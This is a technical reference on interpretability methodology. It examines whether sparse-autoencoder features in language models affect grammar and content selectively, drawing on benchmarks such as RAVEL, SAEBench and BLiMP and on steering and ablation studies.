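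### Sources of error

An average can hide large effects of opposite sign. Ablating a feature for negation might raise sentiment by 1 on "not good" and lower it by 1 on "not bad". If the two cases were equally common, the average effect would be zero, but the average absolute effect would be 1. Absolute values never cancel, so even a negligible feature has an average absolute effect above zero, and we again need to compare it with random features. Neither average shows whether a feature moves both readouts in the same contexts or moves grammar in half of them and content in the other half. Plotting the two effects for each context shows which is happening. A later section covers how effects change with context.

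Using the same contexts to select features and to measure their effects exaggerates the results. In a screen of 16,384 features, a test that 5% of irrelevant features pass by chance would select about 820 even if none had any effect. The error is worse with two readouts, because a search for features with a large effect on grammar and a small one on content favours features whose measured effect on grammar was inflated by chance and whose measured effect on content was reduced by it. On new contexts, the effect on grammar would tend to shrink and the effect on content to grow.

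The usual remedy is to split the data. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured all interventions on another 1,755. Huang and colleagues provide one split with new entities and another with new prompt templates, since a result can hold for one and fail for the other. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead selects 129 features with a statistical procedure that limits the expected proportion of false discoveries to 10%. The procedure tests whether a feature's activations are related to labels in the data, so the effects of intervening on the selected features still need a separate test.

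An effect that is not statistically significant may still be large, though researchers sometimes treat it as zero. Suppose that feature A's effect on content, −0.1, has a standard error of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a side effect more than half as large as A's effect on grammar. To claim that A leaves content alone, the researcher should decide in advance what counts as negligible, say 0.2, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With a standard error of 0.04, the interval would run from about −0.18 to −0.02, so the effect would be significantly different from zero but still negligible. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of contexts, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.04 would take about 56 times as many contexts.

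Even if an ablation's effect is precisely estimated at zero, the model may still represent the property in a distributed way, as *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out. The result can also depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues found that after they ablated the feature for a word in the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions in 96–98% of cases. Ablations in two other families had more lasting effects. So if ablating a feature for school topics leaves the topic unchanged, other features may be supplying the same information.

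The last source of error is general damage to the output, which can move any two readouts together. Matching the size of the edit does not fully control for it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the share of degenerate outputs ranged from 8% to 54% across five unrelated sets of three features, all steered with edits of about the same size. The same target could therefore look either specific or destructive depending on which control set it was compared with, so a researcher needs many. A third readout that neither hypothesis concerns, such as the model's ability to close a bracket, also helps. If an ablation disrupts that as well, the joint change in grammar and content is weak evidence about the feature.

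### Paired scores in RAVEL and SAEBench

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), from 2024, was an early benchmark to score an intervention on both changing its target and leaving other attributes unchanged. The intervention replaces the values of some features with their values on another input. For example, as the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the intervention sets the chosen features on "Paris" to the values they have on "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". If these features carry the continent, the model should answer "Asia". After the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

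Huang and colleagues define two scores for a set of features and a target attribute. The Cause score is the proportion of cases in which the target attribute changes to that of the second entity. The Iso score, for isolation, is the proportion in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is their mean:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

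One part of the benchmark sets a verb's definition against its past tense and its third-person singular form, which makes it a direct comparison of content and grammar. These are the results for an SAE with 16,384 features, on verbs that were not used to select the features:

| Target attribute | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 3.5% | 93.4% | 48% |
| Pronunciation | 3.0% | 85.4% | 44% |
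| Past tense | 87.3% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Singular form | 82.3% | 14.3% | 48% |

The Disentangle scores are all close to 50%, but for opposite reasons. The features selected for definition changed almost nothing, while those selected for past tense changed the past tense and most other attributes too. An intervention that did nothing would score 50%, and so would one that replaced everything about the verb, so the Disentangle score can't substitute for the two scores it averages.

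The results are also weaker evidence about grammatical tense than the labels suggest, because the "past tense" of a verb here is a particular word, such as "walked" or "sang". To change the answer from "walked" to "sang", the features must carry the identity of the verb, which the definition also depends on. A feature that represented only tense would fail the test.

Supervised methods, which learn directions from examples of successful interventions, did not solve the problem for new verbs. One method, trained only for the Cause score, reached 92.0% on past tense, but its Iso score was 11.9%. When Huang and colleagues trained for both scores, Iso rose to 88.4%, but Cause fell to 1.2%. For cities, the method trained for both scores separated continent from language well, but country and language remained entangled under all five supervised methods. These methods had different training objectives,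 so their agreement suggests that the entanglement is in the model itself.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, adapts RAVEL's scores. Huang and colleagues had selected SAE features with a linear classifier, whereas SAEBench learns which features to replace by optimising both scores directly on 7,000 examples, then tests the selection on another 3,000. A supervised method used as a practical upper limit reached an average score of 0.87. SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only cities and Nobel laureates, so it has no verbs and can't show whether an SAE separates grammar from content. It also leaves out the reconstruction error, because adding it back often lowered the scores slightly. An inaccurate SAE can therefore lose points for isolation even if its features are selective.

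*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance. Over five runs on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the Cause score averaged 0.676 and the isolation score 0.736, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The mean of the two scores, 0.706, had a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the scores varied independently, that standard deviation would be about 0.013, so runs with a higher Cause score must have had a lower isolation score. The runs apparently differed in how they balanced changing the target against sparing the rest. Chanin estimates that a difference between two SAEs in a single run must exceed 0.075 to be reliable for the Cause score, but only 0.004 for the mean.

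Chanin also ran the test on a similar SAE after shuffling its decoder directions, and on one with random weights. Both scored about 0.29 on average, compared with 0.70 for the intact SAE. An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5, and these two SAEs probably scored lower because a bad reconstruction also destroys the attributes that the model should keep. The practical range of the score is therefore roughly 0.29 to 0.87. Researchers still use the score. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.698 for Cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.717 overall for newly trained SAEs.

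Chanin advises against using another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, although it looks even closer to a measure of selectivity. The test ablates the features that matter most to the probe for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the probes for other classes. Chanin found that when the test ablated 50 or more features, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data with known features, scores at the standard setting of ten ablated features had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the known features.

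### Two readouts in a True/False task

Tiwari and colleagues applied a two-readout design to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a version of Google's model trained to follow instructions. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. One readout was the model's answer, measured as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The other was a probe for whether the statement was true. Neither readout concerns grammar, but the same design would work if the model produced a verb instead of a true-or-false answer.

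To build the probe, they fitted the activations at layer 20 to two properties of each statement, whether it was true and whether it contained a negation, and kept the direction for truth. This reduces the risk that the probe detects negation instead of falsehood. The probe scored a random true statement higher than a random false one 98% of the time.

The study then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at that layer in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of the dot product between a feature's decoder direction and the probe's weights. The model ranking used the average size of the gradient of the True/False logit difference with respect to the feature's activation. The top 100 features in each ranking shared 12 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.6 features on average. The rankings are therefore related,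 but most features near the top of one are not near the top of the other.

From these rankings, the researchers formed three equal-sized sets. The shared set contained features near the top of both rankings, the probe-only set contained the highest features in the probe ranking that were not near the top of the model ranking, and the random set came from the remaining features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Every output was still either "True" or "False".

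The probe showed the opposite pattern. Its score shifted by 0.24 of its original size when the researchers ablated probe-only features, but by only 0.05 when they ablated shared features. The shared features had a large effect on the answer and a small one on the probe, so a feature can rank near the top of both rankings without having a large effect on both readouts.

The first-order rule helps to explain why, because the effect of an ablation depends on the feature's activation, which both rankings leave out. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute little to its score because it is rarely active on these statements. The shared set also takes features from further down the probe ranking, while the probe-only set starts near the top. To take activation into account, the researchers trained a selection of features, called a mask, to reproduce the probe's score from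 as few active features as possible. They then compared several sets of 16 features:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the model ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The mask moved both readouts more than any other set, although it had only three features in common with the top 16 of the probe ranking. If "shared" meant shared by effect, the term would fit the mask. Every selected set moved both readouts more than the random features did, so all of them are entangled by the standard of the worked example. How strongly each set favours one readout is harder to judge, because one column is a proportion of answers, the other is a relative change in a score, and neither is in units of baseline spread. The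 flip rate also misses any change in the logit difference that doesn't cross zero.

The random features are a weak control for the size of the edit, because they match the selected sets only in number and ablating them barely changed the model's predictions. Comparing the selected sets with each other is more convincing. The features ranked highest by the probe made up 13.9% of the length of the residual stream vector and the shared set only 5.7%, yet ablating the shared set flipped twice as many answers, so the size of the edit cannot explain the difference.

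The researchers also ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Ablating the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only set and 1.0% for the random set. The three sets ranked in the same order as in the main comparison, but the shared set's advantage over the probe-only set was smaller. Despite their name, the probe-only features clearly affect the answer too.

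Across 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differed: 12% of "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of "False" answers. The ablation mostly pushed answers towards "False" and did not make the model more truthful, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

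Some effects in the study also cancelled out. As more shared features were ablated, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last 30 features pushed the answer the other way. At 96 features, the average difference between the two logits was only 0.10, down from 2.28 before the ablation. It was this small because the model was still giving confident answers, some "True" and some "False", which offset each other in the average. The average absolute difference never fell below 1.7.

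## Steering voice, tense, sentiment and domain

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steered SAE features for two grammatical concepts (voice and tense) and two content concepts (sentiment and domain), and measured all four concepts each time. Most features seemed to track a single concept as the model processed text, but steering such a feature often changed several.

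### Sentences with known labels

In ordinary text, form and content tend to occur together. Scientific writing uses the passive more than fiction does, for instance, so a feature that responds to both could simply reflect the data. To avoid this, Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each. The rules carry labels. A positive subject from the news can become "the successful team", and a negative verb can become "criticizes". Every sentence therefore has a known value for each concept:

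| Concept | Kind | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Grammar | active, passive |
| Tense | Grammar | present, past |
| Sentiment | Content | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | Content | news, science, fantasy, other |

For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news.

The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set has 1,007. By default the concepts are almost uncorrelated. To see how correlated data affect an SAE, the researchers also sampled training sets in which positive sentiment and the science domain had a correlation between 0.1 and 1. In another experiment they correlated past tense with passive voice. Neither experiment correlated a grammatical concept with a content concept, so the study does not show how that would affect an SAE.

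Although the labels are independent, a single word can express several of them. The verb "criticizes" marks the present tense, the active voice and negative sentiment, so a feature for a single verb could represent three of the four concepts. The ending "-ed" occurs in both the active past ("celebrated") and the passive present ("is endorsed").

The study used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing their weights, and trained four types of SAE on their activations. The ReLU type has the encoder described at the start of this reference. Top-K SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features, here 128, and set the rest to zero. SpADE SAEs can represent concepts that no linear boundary separates. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) introduced, are trained on the difference between two sentences' activations, so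 each feature should represent something that changed between the sentences. The SSAEs used activations from the final layer, and the other types used the middle layer. For comparison, the study also included public SAEs trained by other groups on ordinary text.

The ReLU SAEs were barely sparse, with about half of their features active at a time in Gemma and more than 40% in Pythia. In the Top-K SAEs, fewer than 3% were active at a time. The Top-K results are therefore a better guide to the SAEs that researchers normally use.

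### How well features track the concepts

Before steering anything, Mueller and colleagues measured how closely feature activations match the labels. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) takes each concept value, such as "past" or "fantasy", and finds the feature whose activation correlates best with it on the training sentences. It then averages the correlations of these features on the test sentences:

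$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho(\hat f_j, z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the label, $\hat f_j$ is the activation of its best feature and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The researchers first averaged over the values of each concept, so that domain, which has four values, would not count more than tense.

Linear probes scored well above every type of SAE until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best. The public SAEs were not trained on these sentences, but they did about as well as the best of the newly trained SAEs and were much better at recovering the past tense.

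A low MCC has several possible causes. One feature may mix two concepts, or one concept may be spread over many features. DCI-ES, a set of scores from research on disentangled representations, tells these apart. It trains classifiers to predict the concepts from all the features together and records how important each feature is for each concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$. The disentanglement of the feature is

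$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature scores 1 if it helps to predict only tense, 0.5 if it is equally important for tense and sentiment, and 0 if it is equally important for all four concepts. Completeness applies the same formula to the importance of each feature for a single concept, so it is high when one feature is enough to predict that concept. Informativeness is the accuracy of the prediction, and explicitness is high when a simple classifier can reach that accuracy.

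Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and fairly low on completeness. Most features therefore track one concept, but each concept is spread over several features. To estimate how many, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most types of SAE, the results levelled off at about ten features, but probes on the ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50. More than ten features may carry a concept, because redundant ones would not improve the probe.

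The disentanglement scores all depend on when features are active, while the effect of steering depends on the features' decoder vectors. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that steering a past-tense feature will change tense and little else.

### The effect of steering one feature

For each of the 11 concept values, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature and set it to five times its highest activation on the training sentences, adding the reconstruction error back. Four probes on the model's final layer, one for each concept, then scored every value of that concept. The resulting effect matrix has a row for each steered value and a column for each measured one. If every feature were selective, the diagonal entries would be large and positive. Entries for other values of the same concept would be negative, since raising "past" has to lower "present", and the remaining entries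 would be close to zero.

The diagonal entries were as expected for every type of SAE, but many entries for unrelated concepts also clearly differed from zero. The effects on unrelated concepts were stronger in Gemma than in Pythia.

Two scores summarise the matrix. Let $e_{ij}$ be the change in the log probability of value $j$ when the researcher steers the feature for value $i$. Selectivity and independence are

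$$S_i = \frac{|e_{ii}|}{\sum_j |e_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad I_i = \frac{|e_{ii}|}{\sum_j |e_{ji}|}$$

where both sums run over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its effects on everything else. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the effects that the other concepts' features have on that value.

The table gives the mean and highest scores in the December 2025 version of the study. The first number in each cell is for an SAE trained on data where positive sentiment and science had a correlation of 0.1, and the second is for an SAE trained on data where the correlation was 0.9.

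| Model | SAE | Mean selectivity | Highest selectivity | Mean independence | Highest independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ReLU | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Pythia | Top-K | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 1.00 |
| Pythia | SSAE | 0.33 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 2.74 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 1.41 |
| Gemma | ReLU | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.16 / 1.06 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
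| Gemma | Top-K | 0.25 / 0.32 | 1.21 / 1.01 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Gemma | SSAE | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.51 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the off-target effects add up to four times the effect on the target. The sum covers nine values when the target is a voice or a tense, eight for a sentiment and seven for a domain, so each off-target value moves on average about half as much as the target.

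A feature that moved all 11 values equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, so a mean of 0.25 is only about twice the score of a feature with no preference. Individual scores also vary widely. In the Top-K SAE for Gemma at a correlation of 0.1, one feature scored 1.21. If the mean covers all 11 values, the other ten features averaged about 0.15. Even for the best feature, the off-target effects added up to 83% of the effect on the target, though each was only about a tenth as large as the effect on the target.

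The formula counts some changes more than once, which lowers the scores. The probabilities of "present" and "past" add up to 1, so a voice feature that pushes sentences towards the past raises one and lowers the other, and the formula counts both changes. If each tense value moved as much as the target and nothing else changed, the selectivity would be 0.5, although the feature affected only one other concept. The table also lacks scores for matched random features, so we can't tell how much of the off-target effect would follow from steering any feature this strongly.

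The averages combine all four concepts, so they do not directly show how often grammar features changed content, but counting the values gives a partial answer. If a voice feature had a selectivity of 0.25 and no effect on content, its off-target effects would all fall on the two tense values, and each would have to move twice as much as the voice value that the researcher was steering. That seems unlikely, so a voice or tense feature with such a low score probably changes content. The argument is weaker for a sentiment feature, which could score 0.25 without changing grammar if each of the four domain values moved as much as the target.

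The correlation in the training data had little consistent effect on selectivity. For SSAEs, selectivity rose with correlation in Pythia and fell in Gemma, and much of the rise in Pythia comes from a single feature with a score of 2.74. Selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause of the entanglement.

### The choice of feature

The scores in the table depend on which feature represents each concept. In the December 2025 version, the researchers chose features by gradient attribution, which uses the first-order rule to estimate how much ablating each feature would lower a probe's score. For each concept, they picked the feature with the highest average estimate, regardless of its effect on the other three concepts.

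In their July 2026 version, Mueller and colleagues changed the main experiment to steer the feature whose activation correlates best with the label, and moved gradient attribution to an appendix. Features chosen by gradient attribution generally had much larger effects and slightly lower selectivity and independence. We'd expect this from a method that selects features for a large effect on the target without accounting for side effects.

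In the comparison, the off-target effects remained even when gradient attribution selected features for their effect on a late readout. This answers the objection that the best-correlated feature, used in the July version, might be a bad choice for steering because features that detect a concept are often poor at producing it.

Steering without an SAE can show the same gap between detection and control. *PoolBench* (2026) compares ways of combining a model's activations over several tokens into one vector for a concept. The methods that detected concepts most accurately did not steer them more specifically. For concepts that responded to steering, such as planning and bureaucratic style, steering generally affected a neighbouring concept about as much as the target.

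Changing one concept may change others because the model has fewer dimensions than concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. Their directions can't all be orthogonal, so changing one concept has to change another. This is unlikely to fully explain Mueller and colleagues' results, because Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and the study measured only 11 values. Selective directions almost certainly exist, but SAE training does not optimize for them.

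### Strong steering and the probes

Mueller and colleagues checked whether their probes were mixing the concepts. On test sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for unrelated ones. They concluded that the off-target effects more likely came from the features than from the probes.

This check covers only ordinary sentences, but steering to five times the highest activation produces activations that no ordinary sentence does. Suppose a tense probe has weights (1, 0.2), tense moves the first coordinate by 3 in either direction, and sentiment moves the second by 0.5. Sentiment then changes the probe's score by only 0.1, far too little to affect its accuracy. But if steering a sentiment feature adds 20 to the second coordinate, the tense score rises by 4, more than the 3 it would rise for a real change from neutral to past tense. Some of the off-target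 effects could therefore come from the probes and not reflect how the model uses tense.

While the first-order rule holds, lowering the steering strength shrinks every effect in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same and selectivity does not improve. In the example, steering by 2 instead of 20 would move the tense score by 0.4, and the effect on sentiment would also be a tenth as large. A lower strength would mainly help by keeping the activations within the range where the probes have been tested.

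The best check would be to measure the text that the steered model writes. The July 2026 version includes a few examples. After "Once upon a time," the unmodified Gemma model wrote about buying a box of pencils. With a science feature steered, it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. The domain changed as intended, but a sentiment classifier might well rate the new story as more negative. With SAEs trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, steering tended to change more than one concept in the text. The examples show that the features affect more than the probe scores, but there are too few to show how often steering for content also changes the voice or tense of the text.

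The artificial sentences also limit the conclusions, because natural text has many more concepts, and they overlap more than these four do. If features are entangled even when the concepts are independent and the labels are perfect, researchers can't assume that features will be selective in harder conditions. But the size of the effect in ordinary use could be quite different. Mueller and colleagues describe the study as an investigation of why steering fails, and leave how often it fails to larger benchmarks.

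### Effects that add up

The researchers also steered two features at once, one for the measured concept and one for an unrelated concept. If the features do not interact, the joint effect on a readout is the sum of the separate effects:

$$\Delta m_{12} = \Delta m_1 + \Delta m_2$$

Mueller and colleagues call this disjointness, and this reference calls it additivity. The sums explained nearly all the variance in the joint effects, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 in every test on Pythia and between 0.93 and 1.00 on Gemma. $R^2$ was no lower when the concepts were strongly correlated in the training data.

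It may seem odd that features can each change several concepts and still not interact. An invented example shows how:

| Edit | Voice | Sentiment | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a voice feature | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Steer a domain feature | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| Steer both | +3 | +3 | +6 |

Each number in the last row is the sum of the two above it, so the effects are perfectly additive, meaning that neither feature alters the effect of the other. Selectivity is a separate property that depends on how many readouts a feature affects on its own, and here both features change all three concepts.

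The first-order rule predicts this pattern. If the changes in activation are $a_1$ and $a_2$, steering both features changes a readout by

$$\Delta m_{12} \approx a_1\,(v_1 \cdot \nabla m) + a_2\,(v_2 \cdot \nabla m)$$

which is a sum whatever the two directions are. They need not be orthogonal to each other. Even two features with identical directions would have additive effects. The December 2025 version took the result as a sign that each feature operates in its own subspace, but a nearly linear response from the later layers would be enough to produce it. The July 2026 version defines disjointness more cautiously, as the absence of interactions.

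For SSAEs, the result may not depend on the model. These SAEs were trained on the final layer, which is also the layer the probes use. If the researchers steered them there, no later layer came between the edit and the probe, so the effects on a linear probe's scores had to add up exactly. The other SAEs provide the real test, because half of the model's layers lie between the edit and the probe.

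### Additivity with more features

The Mueller study combined only two features at a time. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested additivity for 16. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one token position, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a readout such as the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb form. They then fitted a model that gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects up. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the readout's variance that the best such model leaves unexplained:

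$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean of } \big(g(S) - \hat g(S)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

Here $g(S)$ is the readout when the features in subset $S$ remain, and $\hat g(S)$ is the additive prediction. Ma and colleagues fitted the model on 256 subsets and tested it on another 128.

For subject–verb agreement, the median residual was 0.037 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.024 in Mistral-7B and 0.031 in Llama-3.1 8B, so the sum of the individual effects explained at least 96% of the variance. For factual recall, where the readout was the logit of the correct answer, the residuals were higher in all three models, ranging from 0.053 to 0.077. Since each setting has a single readout, the study can't show whether the features behind agreement also affected factual recall.

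An additive model can fit well even when two features interact substantially. Suppose that a logit difference is 0 without two features, 2 with one of them, 1 with the other, and 2 with both. The joint effect is a third smaller than the 3 expected if the effects added. But the best additive model misses each of the four values by only 0.25, so it leaves just 9% of the variance unexplained (0.0625 out of 0.6875). Some pairs of features in Gemma could likewise interact noticeably despite the $R^2$ values near 0.93 in the Mueller study.

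To test whether the SAE's own directions matter, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same total. The SAE features had lower median residuals in all 18 combinations of model and task. For agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotations. SAE features thus combine more simply than arbitrary directions, although they are not trained to do so. Halving the size of the removed contributions made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings, as the first-order rule predicts.

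Ma and colleagues got a very different result when they combined features. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding up the individual effects on accuracy left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including a term for every pair of features reduced this to 39%. The additive model fit engineering questions much better than chemistry questions, with residuals of 0.22 and 0.92.

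Several differences could explain why effects added up well for Mueller and colleagues but badly here. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, which gives many more chances for interaction. In a smaller test, the residual rose from 0.26 with six steering features to 0.78 with 16. The features are also in different layers, so an edit in layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, including those where the other edits are made.

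How the output is measured probably matters as well. A probe's score can rise by any amount, but an answer to a multiple-choice question changes only when one option overtakes another. If the correct option's logit trails the leading option's by 3 and two features each raise it by 2, their effects on the logit add, but accuracy stays at 0 with either feature alone and rises to 1 with both. Effects that add in a probe's score or a logit difference may therefore not add in the verb the model chooses or the answer it gives.

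## Features selected for ungrammatical sentences

A feature that activates only when a sentence breaks a grammatical rule would be a strong candidate for a purely grammatical feature. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for such features in six language models. Ablating the features they selected usually made ungrammatical sentences more likely, as they had hoped, but in most cases it also changed the likelihood of grammatical sentences.

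### Minimal pairs

The sentences came from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which they grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Hardy and Padó count 13, because they treat the limits that a verb's meaning sets on its subject and object as a separate phenomenon. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The six models did so in 74–80% of pairs.

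Comparing unrelated sentences would not isolate grammar, because probability also depends on what a sentence says. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is the intended message and $g$ records whether the speaker expressed it grammatically. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In a minimal pair the message is nearly the same, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. For the same reason, a pair with an unlikely message should have two unlikely sentences. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in English and Chinese: across pairs, the log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were strongly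 correlated. A feature that carries part of the message should therefore affect both sentences.

BLiMP's templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for implausible meanings and a lack of structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences are implausible, but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the comparison remains fair.

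### Selecting and ablating the features

To find candidates, Hardy and Padó gave each SAE feature a sensitivity score, the average difference between its activations on the ungrammatical and the grammatical sentences:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_j(x_{i,t}^{\text{bad}}) - f_j(x_{i,t}^{\text{good}})\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the pairs and $t$ over the tokens. They did this at four layers of each model and took the highest-scoring features as the candidate set. For GPT-2 the set had 15 features.

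The score uses absolute differences, which can favour the wrong features. A feature whose average activation rises from 50 on well-formed sentences to 51 on ungrammatical ones scores 1. A feature that rises from 0 to 0.8 scores only 0.8, although it looks much more like an error detector.

The researchers then ran the model three times on each sentence. In the baseline pass, the SAE was in place and its features kept their values. In the targeted pass, they set the candidate features to zero. In the control pass, they ablated an equal number of random features with non-zero scores, but did not match them to the candidates in activation strength.

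Let $L$ be the log-likelihood of a sentence in the baseline pass and $L'$ its log-likelihood after ablation. The three criteria use these quantities, averaged over pairs:

$$\Delta_{\text{bad}} = L'(\text{bad}) - L(\text{bad})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{good}} = L'(\text{good}) - L(\text{good})$$

$$D' = L'(\text{bad}) - L'(\text{good})$$

- **Effect:** ablation must make ungrammatical sentences more likely, so $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ must be positive and significantly larger than in the control pass.
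- **Stability:** ablation must leave well-formed sentences alone, so $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ must lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and must not differ significantly from the control.
- **Preference:** ablation must affect ungrammatical sentences more than well-formed ones. Hardy and Padó test this by requiring $D'$ to be positive and significantly larger than in the control pass.

They count a phenomenon as confirmed only if one set of features meets all three criteria at the same layer.

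### Results by model and phenomenon

The first number in each cell is how many of the 13 phenomena met the criterion in at least one layer. The number in brackets also includes phenomena that met the numerical condition but failed the statistical test.

| Model | Effect | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 (11) | 6 (6) | 5 (10) | 1 (2) |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 (13) | 0 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
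| Gemma-3 1B | 13 (13) | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8 (8) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 (10) | 0 (1) | 4 (8) | 0 (1) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 (6) | 1 (2) | 3 (9) | 0 (1) |

Of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, 59 met the effect criterion, 12 met the stability criterion and 15 met the preference criterion. Only one met all three. In each Qwen model, one phenomenon met all three numerical conditions but failed at least one of the tests. A study that tested only for an effect on ungrammatical sentences would have reported grammar features for all 13 phenomena in the two smaller Gemma models.

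Even the one success, in GPT-2, is doubtful. Hardy and Padó also list GPT-2's results for each phenomenon at the layer that met the most criteria, and none of these layers meets all three. They attribute the discrepancy to a different rule for choosing layers, but a rule that picks the layer meeting the most criteria should have picked one that met all three.

The list does show how large the side effects were. These are six of its 13 phenomena, with Warstadt and colleagues' examples:

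| Phenomenon | Example of an error | $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{good}}$, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | +0.263 | +0.229 | −0.022 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | +0.185 | +0.046 | +0.018 |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself. | −0.170 | −0.211 | −0.017 |
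| Filler–gap dependency | Brett knew that many waiters find. | +0.594 | +0.204 | +0.037 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys. | +0.439 | +0.129 | −0.050 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle. | +0.084 | +0.016 | +0.029 |

For subject–verb agreement, ablating the features made ungrammatical sentences about 30% more probable, but it also made grammatical ones about 26% more probable. The features lower the probability of sentences in general, and only slightly more when a sentence contains an error. Ablating a single feature instead of 15 did not solve this problem, so combining features with different side effects can't be its only cause.

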